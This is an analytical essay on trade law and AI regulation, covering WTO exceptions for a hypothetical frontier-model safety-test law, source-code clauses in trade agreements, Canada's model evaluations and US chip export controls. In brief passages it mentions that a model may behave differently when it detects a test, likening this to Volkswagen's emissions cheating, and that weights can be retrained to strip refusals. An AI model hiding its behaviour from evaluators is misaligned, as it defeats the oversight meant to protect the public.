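The word "quality" is harder to apply. A test for catastrophic abilities protects people who may never use the model, and customers may find a model excellent even if it would help a terrorist. If a panel read "quality" narrowly, almost any such test would be more burdensome than necessary to ensure quality, and the government would have to rely on the exception for protecting life.

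In 2021 a group of WTO members agreed on further rules for licensing services. The members planned to write these into their schedules as additional commitments, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2022)257* (2022). The rules mainly concern procedure, such as deciding applications within a reasonable time, and they do not include a necessity test. They would do more for a developer waiting for a decision than for one that considers the safety test pointless.

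### The first step in a defence: the aim

The general exceptions in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV have the same structure, and panels use rulings on one to interpret the other. The government must show that its measure pursues a listed aim and, for the aims most relevant to AI, that the measure is necessary. It must then satisfy the opening clause, which bans arbitrary discrimination and disguised trade restrictions.

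The GATT and GATS exceptions both cover public morals and the protection of life and health. GATS adds public order, but only where there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A law against AI-assisted bioweapons fits most naturally under protecting life, while public order might suit a law about models that can shut down banks or power grids. In *US – Gambling*, the panel relied on congressional reports and testimony to find that the US laws addressed fraud, money laundering, underage gambling and addiction, and it accepted all of these as matters of public morals or public order.

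DS623, China's case against American clean-energy tax credits, is the latest test of how far a panel will accept a government's stated aim. The United States said the bonus for using American steel and components protected public morals against Chinese forced labour, theft, coercion and unfair competition. The panel rejected this defence in its January 2026 report, which remains unadopted, but later panels can use its reasoning.

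According to Zhou, in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, the panel recognised that governments have considerable freedom to define their own public morals, and that a moral norm can have an economic side. It accepted, as did China, that Americans regard forced labour and theft as wrong. But it was not convinced that public morals covered the broader Chinese conduct that the United States called unfair competition. China had submitted evidence of American subsidies and of executive orders seeking "dominance" in energy and AI. Naidu reports that this evidence led the panel to doubt that Americans had a general moral objection to "non-market" conduct.

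The panel then examined whether the United States had designed the bonus to protect those morals, since it was not enough that the bonus might happen to do so. The law did not mention morals, and officials such as the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, had defended it on economic grounds. The bonus's structure did not fit the stated aim either. As ASIL explains, a project built with Chinese steel lost the bonus but kept the basic credit, and steel from American allies was also ineligible for the bonus. Even under the strictest rule for manufactured components, up to 45% could come from China. The panel therefore never reached the necessity test.

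Naidu cites Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, who thought conserving natural resources or protecting life would have been a more plausible defence for a climate law. The timing of official statements also matters. In an earlier case about Colombian tariffs, a panel gave little weight to those made after the dispute had begun.

The panel in DS623 questioned whether the tax credits had anything to do with forced labour, not whether forced labour is wrong. A panel could similarly accept that frontier models are dangerous and still find that a particular law has another purpose. If a minister told parliament that the 90-day wait would help domestic laboratories catch up, that statement would give the complainant its best evidence. Legislative findings about catastrophic risk, like those in SB 53, would help the government, as would test results it had collected before it passed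 the law. Support for the domestic AI industry would not by itself prove bad faith, since governments subsidise aircraft makers and still inspect their aircraft.

### Necessity and the missing alternative

*US – Gambling* sets out the order of argument on necessity. The government first presents evidence that its measure is necessary, but it does not have to rule out every milder measure in advance. The complainant has to propose an alternative, and the government must then show why it is not reasonably available. An alternative is not reasonably available if it is merely theoretical, would be prohibitively expensive or technically very difficult, or would provide less protection than the government has chosen.

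The panel had ruled against the United States for refusing to negotiate with Antigua about other ways to control the risks. The WTO Appellate Body reversed that ruling because a panel cannot compare a ban with negotiations whose outcome is uncertain. Antigua had not proposed any other suitable alternative, so the ban passed the necessity test. A complainant that only asked the regulating government to discuss its AI evaluations would probably fail for the same reason. It would need to describe a specific test that the evaluator could run instead.

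The case also shows that a defence can survive even if one of its factual claims fails. The United States claimed that remote gambling attracted organised crime, but the panel found no concrete evidence that it was especially vulnerable to such crime. The ban still passed because the evidence on money laundering, fraud, and underage and compulsive gambling was stronger. Similarly, an AI regulator that cited both bioweapons and loss of human control could fail to prove one danger and still justify its law with the other, if the same test addressed both.

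Evidence about how companies supply the service matters too. The United States could point to the speed, anonymity and international reach of online betting, and the Appellate Body let it regulate remote gambling differently from casinos. A government that tested only remotely supplied models would need a similar explanation, which would be hard to find because a provider can monitor and cut off remote users but loses control of a model that people have downloaded.

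### The opening clause and the horse-racing exemption

The United States lost on the opening clause because the Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to allow American companies to take bets by telephone or online across state lines. The United States replied that this civil statute had not repealed the older criminal bans, but the panel was not persuaded, and the Appellate Body let its finding stand. The United States had argued only that it did not discriminate at all, though it could also have argued that any discrimination was not arbitrary or unjustifiable.

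Antigua was less successful in challenging how officials enforced the bans. The panel had relied on five companies, of which one was foreign and had been prosecuted by the United States, one was domestic with a case pending, and three were domestic with no known prosecution. The Appellate Body found this inadequate without evidence on the total number of suppliers, the general pattern of enforcement and the reasons for not prosecuting. Five cases were weak evidence because the market had hundreds of betting companies. A complainant about AI could have a nearly complete record from very few cases, since five frontier developers might be almost the whole market.

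### Facts that would sink the example law

The example law has a reasonable chance of being upheld under the general exceptions if the test can detect serious dangers and the government acts on the results, though a few added facts would change that.

| Added fact | Main problem | How the government might still justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The law exempts a domestic laboratory | Opening clause | The laboratory never releases its models, or another agency tests them just as strictly |
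| The evaluator refuses foreign test results without giving a reason | Necessity and the opening clause | The foreign test was weaker, or covered an earlier version of the model |
| Ministers presented the law as help for domestic developers | Aim | Earlier documents show a genuine safety purpose that fits the law's design |
| The evaluator can test only one model at a time | Necessity | It cannot find qualified staff or approve outside testers |

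An exemption for a domestic laboratory would be the closest parallel to the horse-racing law. Suppose a national laboratory can release a model without a test, even though it trained the model with twice the threshold amount of computation. The government has said that all models of that size can cause a catastrophe, so it cannot easily explain why this one is safe. The complainant could accept the government's claim about the danger and argue that the exemption is inconsistent with it.

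Refusing foreign results can be just as damaging. Suppose that 60 of the 90 days go to repeating checks that a foreign evaluator has already done to the same standard, and the other 30 to assessing risks to local infrastructure. If the government accepted the foreign results, the wait would fall to 30 days with no loss of protection. Antigua failed to propose a specific alternative of this kind.

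A 1998 ruling on shrimp supports the same conclusion. The United States required shrimp boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from their nets, but it refused shrimp even from boats that used the devices if their home country lacked a programme like the American one. The Appellate Body accepted the aim of protecting turtles but found how the United States applied the rule unjustifiable. The United States later agreed to consider programmes that were comparably effective, and won when Malaysia challenged the revised rules. An AI evaluator could follow that example by publishing what a foreign test must cover and explaining each refusal.

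GATS Article VII allows a government to recognise another country's tests, either by agreement with that country or on its own. If it does so by agreement, the government must give other members an adequate opportunity to negotiate similar recognition. If it acts on its own, it must give them an adequate opportunity to show that their tests should be recognised too. A government that accepts results from a close ally's evaluator therefore could not refuse to consider equally good results from elsewhere.

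### China's complaint about the EU Cybersecurity Act

In June 2026, China objected in the WTO's Council for Trade in Services to the EU's proposed revision of its Cybersecurity Act. The proposal would let the EU identify "countries posing cybersecurity concerns" on the basis of "non-technical risks" and restrict "high-risk suppliers" in 18 sectors. A non-technical risk typically concerns who controls a supplier, for example whether its home government could order it to hand over customers' data. Testing a product may not reveal this type of risk.

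China said the proposal would breach the EU's commitments on market access and national treatment, the most-favoured-nation rule, and the duty of impartial administration in Article VI of GATS. Kanth reports that China called the plan disguised industrial protection and asked the EU to delete or substantially revise the three categories. His account includes no reply from the EU. The EU could argue that a supplier's legal duties to its home government are a real security risk, and that countries that impose such duties are not in the same position as countries that do not. It could then invoke the public order exception in GATS or the separate security exception.

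China's objection to the premise would be hard to prove or disprove. Experts can look for a flaw in software, but a panel would have to judge what a foreign government might order a company to do in a future crisis. China would have a better case if the EU named it but left out another country with similar powers over its companies. The panel could settle that complaint by comparing the two countries' laws.

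The proposal is not yet law, so for now China can only press the EU to change it. A frontier model from a country that the regulating government distrusts could face the same problem, because its developer could pass every technical test and still not overcome an objection to its home government.

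## Testing access to models and the source-code clauses of trade agreements

A state evaluator can learn a good deal about a frontier model by asking it questions, but some tests need more access. For example, an evaluator with a copy of the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which better shows what a thief or a determined user could get out of it. Several trade agreements, however, bar governments from demanding source code as a condition of sale. A government that relies on such a clause can object to what the evaluator asks for without disputing that frontier models are dangerous.

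No panel appears to have interpreted these clauses. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* (2026), maintained by the trade compliance association ICPA, had found no completed panel report on the USMCA's digital chapter by October 2026.

### What the clauses forbid

The USMCA has the broadest ban of the three agreements compared here. Under Article 19.16, as reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, a member may not require access to the source code of software owned by a person of another member as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code". Under the agreement, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. The article's second paragraph lets a regulator or court obtain the code or algorithm for a "specific investigation,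 inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

The CPTPP took its Article 14.17 from the earlier Trans-Pacific Partnership, whose text appears in IP-Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015). The article covers only mass-market software, excludes software used for critical infrastructure and doesn't mention algorithms. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, prefers this version in its *Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2025) because it doesn't limit access to cases where an investigation has begun and lets governments require changes to code so that software complies with the law. But the CPTPP has no exception written for regulators who want to read the code of mass-market software, so they would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions and show that they needed access.

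The EU's trade agreement with New Zealand, in force since May 2024, gives regulators much more access. Article 12.11 lets them see source code before or after a sale to check that software complies with the law. The European Parliament wants future digital trade agreements to preserve the technical access that regulators need to enforce the AI Act. It also wants independent researchers and civil society to have access to source code and algorithms.

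| | USMCA | CPTPP | EU–New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | All | Mass-market, except for critical infrastructure | All |
| Algorithms | If expressed in the source code | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Access for regulators | For a specific investigation, inspection or examination, among other purposes | No express exception | Before or after sale, to check compliance |
| Access for outside assessors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included, if they assess conformity |

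Many pairs of governments have no source-code clause between them. China, for instance, has none it could use against the EU. It could cite the WTO's rules on trade secrets, but those rules do not forbid regulators from asking for such secrets.

### Whether model weights are source code

Programmers write source code as instructions that people can read and computers can carry out. Training produces a model's weights, which people don't write and can't read as instructions. A fairly short program loads the weights and uses them to calculate the model's answers. On an ordinary reading, the term "source code" covers that program but not the weights, which are data.

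A complainant could reply that the weights determine what the model does, as source code does in older software. It could add that the clause exists to protect commercial secrets, and that the weights are a developer's most valuable secret. It might also call the weights part of an algorithm, since the model reaches each answer through a defined sequence of calculations. But the USMCA protects an algorithm only if it is expressed in the source code, and developers normally store the weights in a separate file.

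The software industry's requests also suggest that the existing clause may not cover weights. In its comments on the USMCA, CCIA (2025), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, asked for a new annex in which the three governments would promise not to require disclosure of weights as a condition for marketing an AI application. In other comments, quoted in The Express Tribune's *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026), CCIA listed source code, algorithms, model weights and training data as separate items. This is modest evidence, because lobbyists often ask for explicit protection even when they believe a treaty already provides it. ICPA says the agreement does not expressly address weights or training data.

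Training code is clearly source code, but the clause may not protect it either. The USMCA forbids a government from demanding a program's source code as a condition for selling "that software" or products containing it. A developer sells the trained model but keeps the program that trained it. Unless a panel decided that the model contains the training program, the clause would protect the code that runs the model, which an evaluator probably needs least, but not the secrets that developers most want to keep.

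### The example law and "specific" examinations

The example law does not specify how much access the state evaluator needs, so whether the law conflicts with Article 19.16 depends on how much access the evaluator demands.

| What the evaluator demands before sale | Whether USMCA Article 19.16 forbids it |
|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | No |
| The weights | Probably not |
| Training data and logs | Probably not |
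| The code that trained the model | Doubtful, because the developer does not sell it |
| The code that runs the model | Yes, unless the exception applies |

Even the last answer is uncertain for a hosted model. The article protects software that people import, distribute, sell or use in the regulating country, but a hosted model may run on a server abroad. The complainant would argue that customers still use it in the regulating country.

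If the evaluator demands protected code, the government has to show that a routine test is a "specific" examination. Critics of the clause assume a routine test does not qualify. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, argues in Policy Options (2026) that regulators can see code only after harm has occurred and someone has complained. Public Citizen likewise describes the exception as limited to a specific investigation or proceeding.

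Both leave out two words in the treaty, "inspection" and "examination", which do not normally imply that anyone suspects wrongdoing. American bank examiners, for example, visit healthy banks on a regular schedule. The regulating government could argue that each test is specific because it concerns one named model and has a defined purpose. The complainant would answer that any condition of sale could then count as an examination, so the ban would forbid nothing. That overstates the problem, because the ban would still stop a government from making a developer give its code to a local partner or publish it. The regulating government's reading seems slightly better, but a cautious legislature would not rely on it.

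The example law could also easily fall outside the exception, which allows disclosure to a "regulatory body". A research institute with no regulatory powers might not qualify, and neither might a private testing company.

A government might try to avoid the question by arguing that its demand for code falls outside the digital chapter altogether. ICPA notes that the chapter excludes information held by governments. A similar exclusion in the UK government's *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement (FTA) Chapter 14 Digital Trade* also covers measures for collecting such information, and the government could describe its demand as one of these measures. A panel would probably reject this argument, because regulators would hardly need a special exception for inspections if the chapter didn't apply to any of their demands.

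A complainant may do better with Article 19.11 of the USMCA, which forbids members to restrict cross-border transfers of information for business. A law that stops a foreign developer from answering customers' questions for 90 days arguably restricts such transfers. The government could reply that the restriction is necessary for a legitimate public policy objective and no greater than it needs to be. The two sides would then be arguing again about the length of the wait, and it would hardly matter whether the evaluator sees any code.

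### Forced technology transfer and blocked audits

Governments wrote these clauses to prevent forced technology transfer, in which a state makes a foreign company reveal its secrets as a condition of market entry and may pass them to a domestic rival. USTR's *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Fact Sheet* presents Article 19.16 as protection against forced disclosure of proprietary code and algorithms. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts the article among the digital chapter's most important commitments. The Express Tribune reports that the Telecoms Industry Association has urged USTR to resist attempts "by China and others" to make companies disclose source code.

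This argument is stronger for weights than for code, because the weights are the trained model itself, while a thief who has only the source code still has to pay for the computation to train one. Each copy of the weights that an evaluator holds gives thieves another target, which is a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

Opponents say the clauses stop regulators from finding problems in time. Public Citizen argues that a regulator may be unable to justify an investigation until it has seen the code. It compares the clauses to letting pharmaceutical companies sell drugs without Food and Drug Administration approval. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky asked USTR to remove the source-code provisions from the USMCA (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, wants a right to audit, and Policy Options proposes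 audits on a fixed schedule for defined kinds of systems.

The comparison with drugs is overstated, because the clause lets a government require a safety test and refuse a model that fails. Public Citizen's Volkswagen example is more convincing. The company sold millions of cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and Public Citizen argues that inspecting the code could have exposed it. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so its answers alone may mislead an evaluator. But reading the source code would not reveal this, since a model's behaviour comes from its weights. Critics who want better safety tests therefore have more reason to worry about the clause being extended to weights than about its present form.

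CCIA replies that there is no credible evidence that the existing rules have constrained reasonable laws in the United States. Nobody has brought a case, but a legislature could have dropped an audit requirement on its lawyers' advice, which would leave little evidence.

Its proposed annex would constrain the example law far more than Article 19.16 does. The annex would protect weights, require members to accept each other's conformity assessments, and require AI rules to use "reasonable metrics of risk" and avoid arbitrary thresholds of computing power that disadvantage particular suppliers. A complainant could then challenge the law's threshold directly, and a panel would have to decide whether 10^26 operations is a reasonable metric of risk.

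### The US reversal of 2023

The United States promoted source-code clauses for years, but in October 2023, under President Biden, USTR withdrew its support in WTO e-commerce talks for proposals on source code, free data flows and the location of servers. It said that Congress needed room to debate how to regulate large technology companies. The decision did not change US obligations under the USMCA.

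The Trump administration has moved back towards the earlier policy and included limits on source-code demands in some of its bilateral Agreements on Reciprocal Trade. Its aims for Canada and Mexico are less clear. ICPA expects the administration to defend Article 19.16 but had found no published US proposal on weights by October 2026. Policy Options refers to an AI annex "that the U.S. is proposing", but the annex it describes is CCIA's.

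On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA in its current form, which started annual reviews that can continue until 2036. Canada suspended its talks with Washington in August. Article 19.16 stays in force in the meantime.

### The WTO e-commerce agreement and customs duties

The WTO talks produced an agreement in July 2024 that has no source-code clause. According to Digital Watch's *E-commerce agreement expected to move forward on an interim basis*, it covers matters such as electronic signatures, paperless trade and personal data, and includes a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The agreement would neither stop evaluators from demanding code or weights nor give them a right to either.

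The E-Commerce Agreement's legal status is also disputed. Adding it to the WTO's agreements requires consensus, which its supporters have not obtained. On 28 March 2026, 66 members adopted interim arrangements to apply it among themselves, according to eTrade for all's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026). Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Singapore and China defended the arrangements in July against questions from the US, Brazil, India and Pakistan. Third World Network quotes unnamed trade envoys who consider the arrangements inconsistent with the WTO's founding agreement. As long as the E-Commerce Agreement remains outside the WTO's rules, a government cannot bring an ordinary WTO dispute under it.

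The promise on customs duties became more important when a wider one, the WTO's moratorium on duties for electronic transmissions, lapsed at the end of March 2026. Members had renewed it repeatedly since 1998. The Nation reports that Türkiye later dropped its objection to an extension but Brazil did not. The United States then started a pact among willing members not to charge such duties, according to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*. An October meeting of the WTO's General Council did not revive the moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

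A country outside these arrangements could now try to charge a duty when someone downloads a foreign model. Remote access is less clear, because members never agreed exactly what counted as an electronic transmission, and a subscription to a hosted model looks more like a service than an import. A 10% charge on a $20 monthly subscription might add $2 to the customer's bill. If the government had promised national treatment in that sector under GATS, it would have to explain why domestic providers did not pay the same charge. The USMCA separately bans customs duties on digital products sent electronically between its members, so the lapse changes little in North America.

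None of this affects the example law, because the moratorium concerned customs duties and never limited a government's power to test a model or keep it off the market.

### Canada's public model evaluations

Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 has become a test of how far these clauses reach. In *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada promises to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute so that it can "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". The Legal 500 puts the funding at $50 million and adds that the strategy proposes a certification scheme for trusted AI.

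The trade lawyer Barry Appleton (2026), in *The Rules Washington Is Writing*, argues that Canada announced these plans without first protecting them legally. He says that the evaluations are in tension with the USMCA's provisions on data flows and intellectual property, and that the strategy as a whole falls into categories that USTR treats as trade barriers.

The treaty text gives Appleton's legal argument little support so far. Article 19.16 applies when a government makes access to code a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software, and the strategy does not make an evaluation a condition for any of these. An institute that tests a model through its public interface, or with the developer's consent, does not require anything the article forbids. An evaluation also does not restrict the flow of data across a border. *The Code Canada Has Not Written* (Appleton, 2026)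 cites Article 19.14 as the rule on data flows and Article 19.17 as its privacy exception, but in the treaty Article 19.14 concerns cooperation and Article 19.17 concerns the liability of online services.

If Canada made certification compulsory before sale and the institute insisted on seeing the code that runs a model, Canada would need to rely on the exception for specific examinations and show that the institute was a regulatory body. The word "transparent" could also conflict with the exception, which requires safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Canada could publish its findings about a model's abilities, but not the code.

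Appleton proposes a way to avoid most of these problems. He would make evaluation mandatory for high-risk systems but judge them by their outputs, without requiring developers to disclose source code. He would also use the USMCA's security exception as a further defence. Such a law would be fairly safe under Article 19.16, though evaluators would have to accept that a model might behave differently during a test. His warning about politics is more persuasive than his reading of the treaty, since USTR can call a measure a trade barrier whether or not it breaks the agreement.

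## Challenging export controls on chips and models

A WTO complaint against export controls on AI chips is simpler than one against a safety test imposed on foreign AI developers. GATT Article XI bans most export restrictions, and Article I requires equal treatment for exports to different WTO members. Neither article includes a necessity test, so a complainant can show a breach without disputing the claim that advanced chips would strengthen a hostile army. That claim becomes relevant when the defending government invokes an exception, usually the one for security.

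No WTO panel has ruled on whether a security-based export control breaches either article. When the GATT countries voted on such a control in 1949, they sided with the United States by 17 votes to 1. Controls on access to models are harder to challenge than controls on chips, because GATT covers only goods and GATS gives foreign customers little protection.

### How the American chip controls work

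The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence, starting from a list of controlled items. AI chips fall under entry 3A090, which covers any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). This measure combines the speed of a chip's calculations with their precision. The entry also covers some slower chips that are powerful for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them.

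Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to ship these chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply a company anywhere if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A separate Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that the US government considers a security concern. China told the WTO that US officials usually refuse licences to supply them, according to Jaffe's *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2026).

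The controls also cover some goods made abroad with American technology. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American tools can need a US licence even if it never passes through the United States. The Bureau added to these rules in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

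Under the 2023 rules, American officials applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for China and a presumption of approval to those for listed countries that were not under an arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

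The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they cannot buy. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to TechCrunch figures cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre changes whom it serves.

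The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers. It formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled exports of model weights but which the government had never enforced.

### The June order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department first used its export-control powers to restrict foreign access to a frontier model on 12 June 2026. After reports that users could override the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not admit only Americans, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department let some vetted users back into Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the law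 firm HSF Kramer (2026).

The order treated a model's answer to a foreigner as an export. Since no goods crossed a border, a complainant would probably have to rely on GATS. Its main duties protect foreign services and their suppliers, so they would not cover a Canadian business customer that loses access to an American model.

A complainant might get around this if the customer is also a supplier. Suppose a Canadian company uses Fable to provide legal software to clients in the United States, where its American rivals are still allowed to use the model. If the United States has promised national treatment in that sector, Canada could argue that the order puts a foreign supplier at a disadvantage. HSF Kramer mentions a similar real case, in which Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the loss of access. But Anthropic's shutdown cut off Americans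 too, so in practice there was little discrimination to challenge.

The order also ended after 18 days, long before the 60-day consultation period would have ended. A complainant might do better to challenge a general practice of issuing such orders. HSF Kramer reports that the Bureau increasingly uses "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on one named company. But a single order against a model developer would not prove that such a practice exists.

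### China's complaint about the chip controls

China requested consultations in DS615, its complaint about the chip controls, on 12 December 2022, two months after the first of the current US rules. It revised the request in February 2023 and extended it in September 2023 and January 2025 as the US expanded the controls.

| Provision | What China alleges | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GATT I:1 | Exports to China face stricter rules than exports of like products to other members | No panel has applied the article to security-based export controls |
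| GATT XI:1 | The controls restrict exports to China | The United States could argue that the ban on export licences concerns quotas |
| GATT X:1 | Officials told some chip companies to apply for licences before publishing the rules | Depends on evidence about 2022 |
| GATT X:3 | The United States does not administer the controls uniformly, impartially and reasonably | Needs proof of how officials handle applications |
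| TRIMs 2 | The controls are investment measures that breach GATT Article XI | Adds little unless the Article XI claim succeeds |
| TRIPS 28 | The controls stop patent owners from selling or licensing their patents | The article may not override other laws on whom an owner can deal with |
| GATS VI | The United States unreasonably administers its limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers | Concerns administration more than the limits themselves |

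The United States agreed to consult but replied that national security is a political matter that WTO dispute settlement cannot review. It turned down Russia's request to join the talks and accepted Taiwan's. Taiwan had cited its 26% share of global semiconductor revenue (USTR, 2023). USTR's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the dispute (DS615) as pending and shows no panel. There is no public sign that China has requested one since.

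China also objects to the purpose of the controls, alleging that the United States restricts chips for civilian use to preserve its technological lead. China could cite the Bureau's January 2026 rule, which refers to "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". But a breach of Article I or XI does not depend on purpose, so this evidence would matter mainly against a security defence.

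### Whether a licence requirement restricts exports

Article XI:1 forbids "prohibitions or restrictions" on exports, expressly including those that governments impose through export licences. On a plain reading, this covers a licensing system with a presumption of denial.

Earlier rulings that Jaffe describes support that reading. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had restricted exports by taking up to three months to issue licences for chips bound for countries other than the United States. In 1999 a WTO panel on Indian import licences held that any licensing system is a restriction if officials have discretion to refuse, since some goods may never get through. Another panel on China's raw material exports objected that officials could demand an undefined number of extra documents.

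Jaffe nevertheless concludes that even the question of breach is a close call. He suggests that Article XI was meant to replace quotas with tariffs, so its reference to export licences may cover only those that allocate a quota. He also notes that in 2014 the United States, the EU and Japan used Article XI against China's quotas on rare earths, but not against its rules on which companies could export them. The panel on raw materials said that a licence does not breach Article XI if it merely carries out a measure that another provision, such as the security exception, justifies. A panel that expected the United States to win on security might therefore never find a breach.

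The arguments for a breach seem stronger. In the rare-earths case, the complainants had an easier claim against the rules on exporters, and won it, because China had made extra promises about trading rights when it joined the WTO. The raw-materials ruling is weak authority on licences because the Appellate Body declared that part moot after finding that the complainants had not stated the claim clearly enough. The security exception also expressly covers traffic in arms and in goods for a military establishment, which would hardly be necessary if Article XI did not apply to such exports.

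WTO practice also supports this view. Since 2012, members have had to notify the WTO of all their quantitative restrictions, including discretionary licences, and name the provision that justifies each one. WTO guidance lists the security exception among the possible justifications, and Jaffe acknowledges that this suggests Article XI covers security controls. He knows of no US notification of the chip controls.

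The January 2026 rule makes the claim even easier to argue because it sets a limit very much like a quota. If American customers have received 400,000 H200 chips, Chinese customers can receive no more than 200,000. This limits quantity even if Article XI covers only quota licences. The United States might cite the article's exception for temporary measures against critical shortages, since exporters must put American orders first, but the limit applies even when chips are not in short supply.

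A licensing rule can restrict trade without banning it, as a dispute between South Korea and Japan suggests. In 2019 Japan stopped allowing bulk licences for exports of three chip-making materials to South Korea, while still allowing them for other countries. Korea complained under Articles I and XI, among others (DS590), but withdrew the case in March 2023 before any ruling. Jaffe cites research by Ryo Makioka and Hongyong Zhang, who found that the controls drastically cut trade in the affected chemicals between the two countries. A complainant could use similar trade data to show that extra paperwork restricts trade.

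It is less clear whether Article XI covers the rules on foreign-made chips. When a Taiwanese factory needs a US licence to sell chips to China, the chips are not exported from American territory. The United States could argue that each member is responsible only for exports from its own territory. China could reply that the article covers any product destined for another member and does not specify where the product must come from.

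### Whether governments may treat destinations differently

The most-favoured-nation rule in Article I of the GATT expressly covers export formalities. An H200 chip going to Japan is the same product as one going to China, so the United States could not argue that the danger of exporting to China makes the two products unlike. A government could make an argument based on danger in a dispute over asbestos or over two AI models of different sizes, where the products themselves differ.

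Jaffe calls China's argument straightforward but doubts that a panel would accept it, because Western governments have coordinated their export controls since 1949, soon after GATT began, and this long practice makes such controls look legitimate. He also points out that the complainants against China's rare-earth controls did not invoke Article I. This is weak evidence, because those controls applied to all foreign buyers and so did not discriminate between destinations.

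The best precedent for the United States is Czechoslovakia's complaint of 1949. Czechoslovakia objected that US exporters needed licences for some destinations, particularly in eastern Europe, but not for others. The United States replied that Article I of GATT does not require the same formalities for every country when the restrictions serve security. Pakistan's delegate argued that a pioneer of GATT would not have violated such a fundamental article, and that in any case only the security exception needed examination. Cuba's delegate thought that the security exception overrode Article I, so there was no need to interpret Article I.

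The chairman took the same approach and declined to ask the delegates whether the controls conformed to Article I. The delegates rejected a proposal for a working party, then decided by 17 votes to 1 that the United States had not failed to carry out its obligations. Czechoslovakia, which had brought the complaint, cast the one opposing vote.

That vote helps a government that invokes security, but it does not establish that unequal licensing complies with Article I, because the delegates deliberately left that question open. Jaffe reads the record the same way. He doubts the Article I claim mainly because of the lack of rulings, though he suggests that rulings may be lacking because governments avoid litigating over security. He also mentions studies by Iryna Bogdanova (2021) and by Tao Du and Ziwen Ye (2023) that suggested such controls might breach basic GATT duties, but he considers their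 analysis too brief.

The November 2026 rule gives several other governments a similar claim. An exporter now needs a licence to send an advanced chip to a Brazilian or Malaysian company but not to a Japanese one. The United States justifies the difference by saying that Brazilian and Malaysian buyers are more likely to pass chips on. This reason concerns the countries rather than the chips, and it would again matter only as part of a defence. Malaysia would also have a simpler claim than China about rented computing power, because the chips are going to Malaysia, whereas the Chinese customer loses a service from a Malaysian data centre.

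The exception for American-owned buyers is harder to attack. It lets an American company's data centre in Brazil buy chips on easier terms than a local rival can. For exports, Article I prohibits discrimination between destinations, and GATT's national-treatment rule prohibits discrimination against imported products in favour of domestic ones. Neither rule covers discrimination between buyers based on who owns them.

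### Why China has not asked for a panel

China could have asked for a panel in 2023 and has not publicly explained why it didn't. One likely reason is that the United States could appeal to the vacant Appellate Body. But that risk did not stop China from taking the American clean-energy credits to a panel in 2024, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

The security defence is probably part of the difference. A panel that accepted it would endorse the chip controls. If the panel rejected it, other governments could cite the ruling against China's own export controls.

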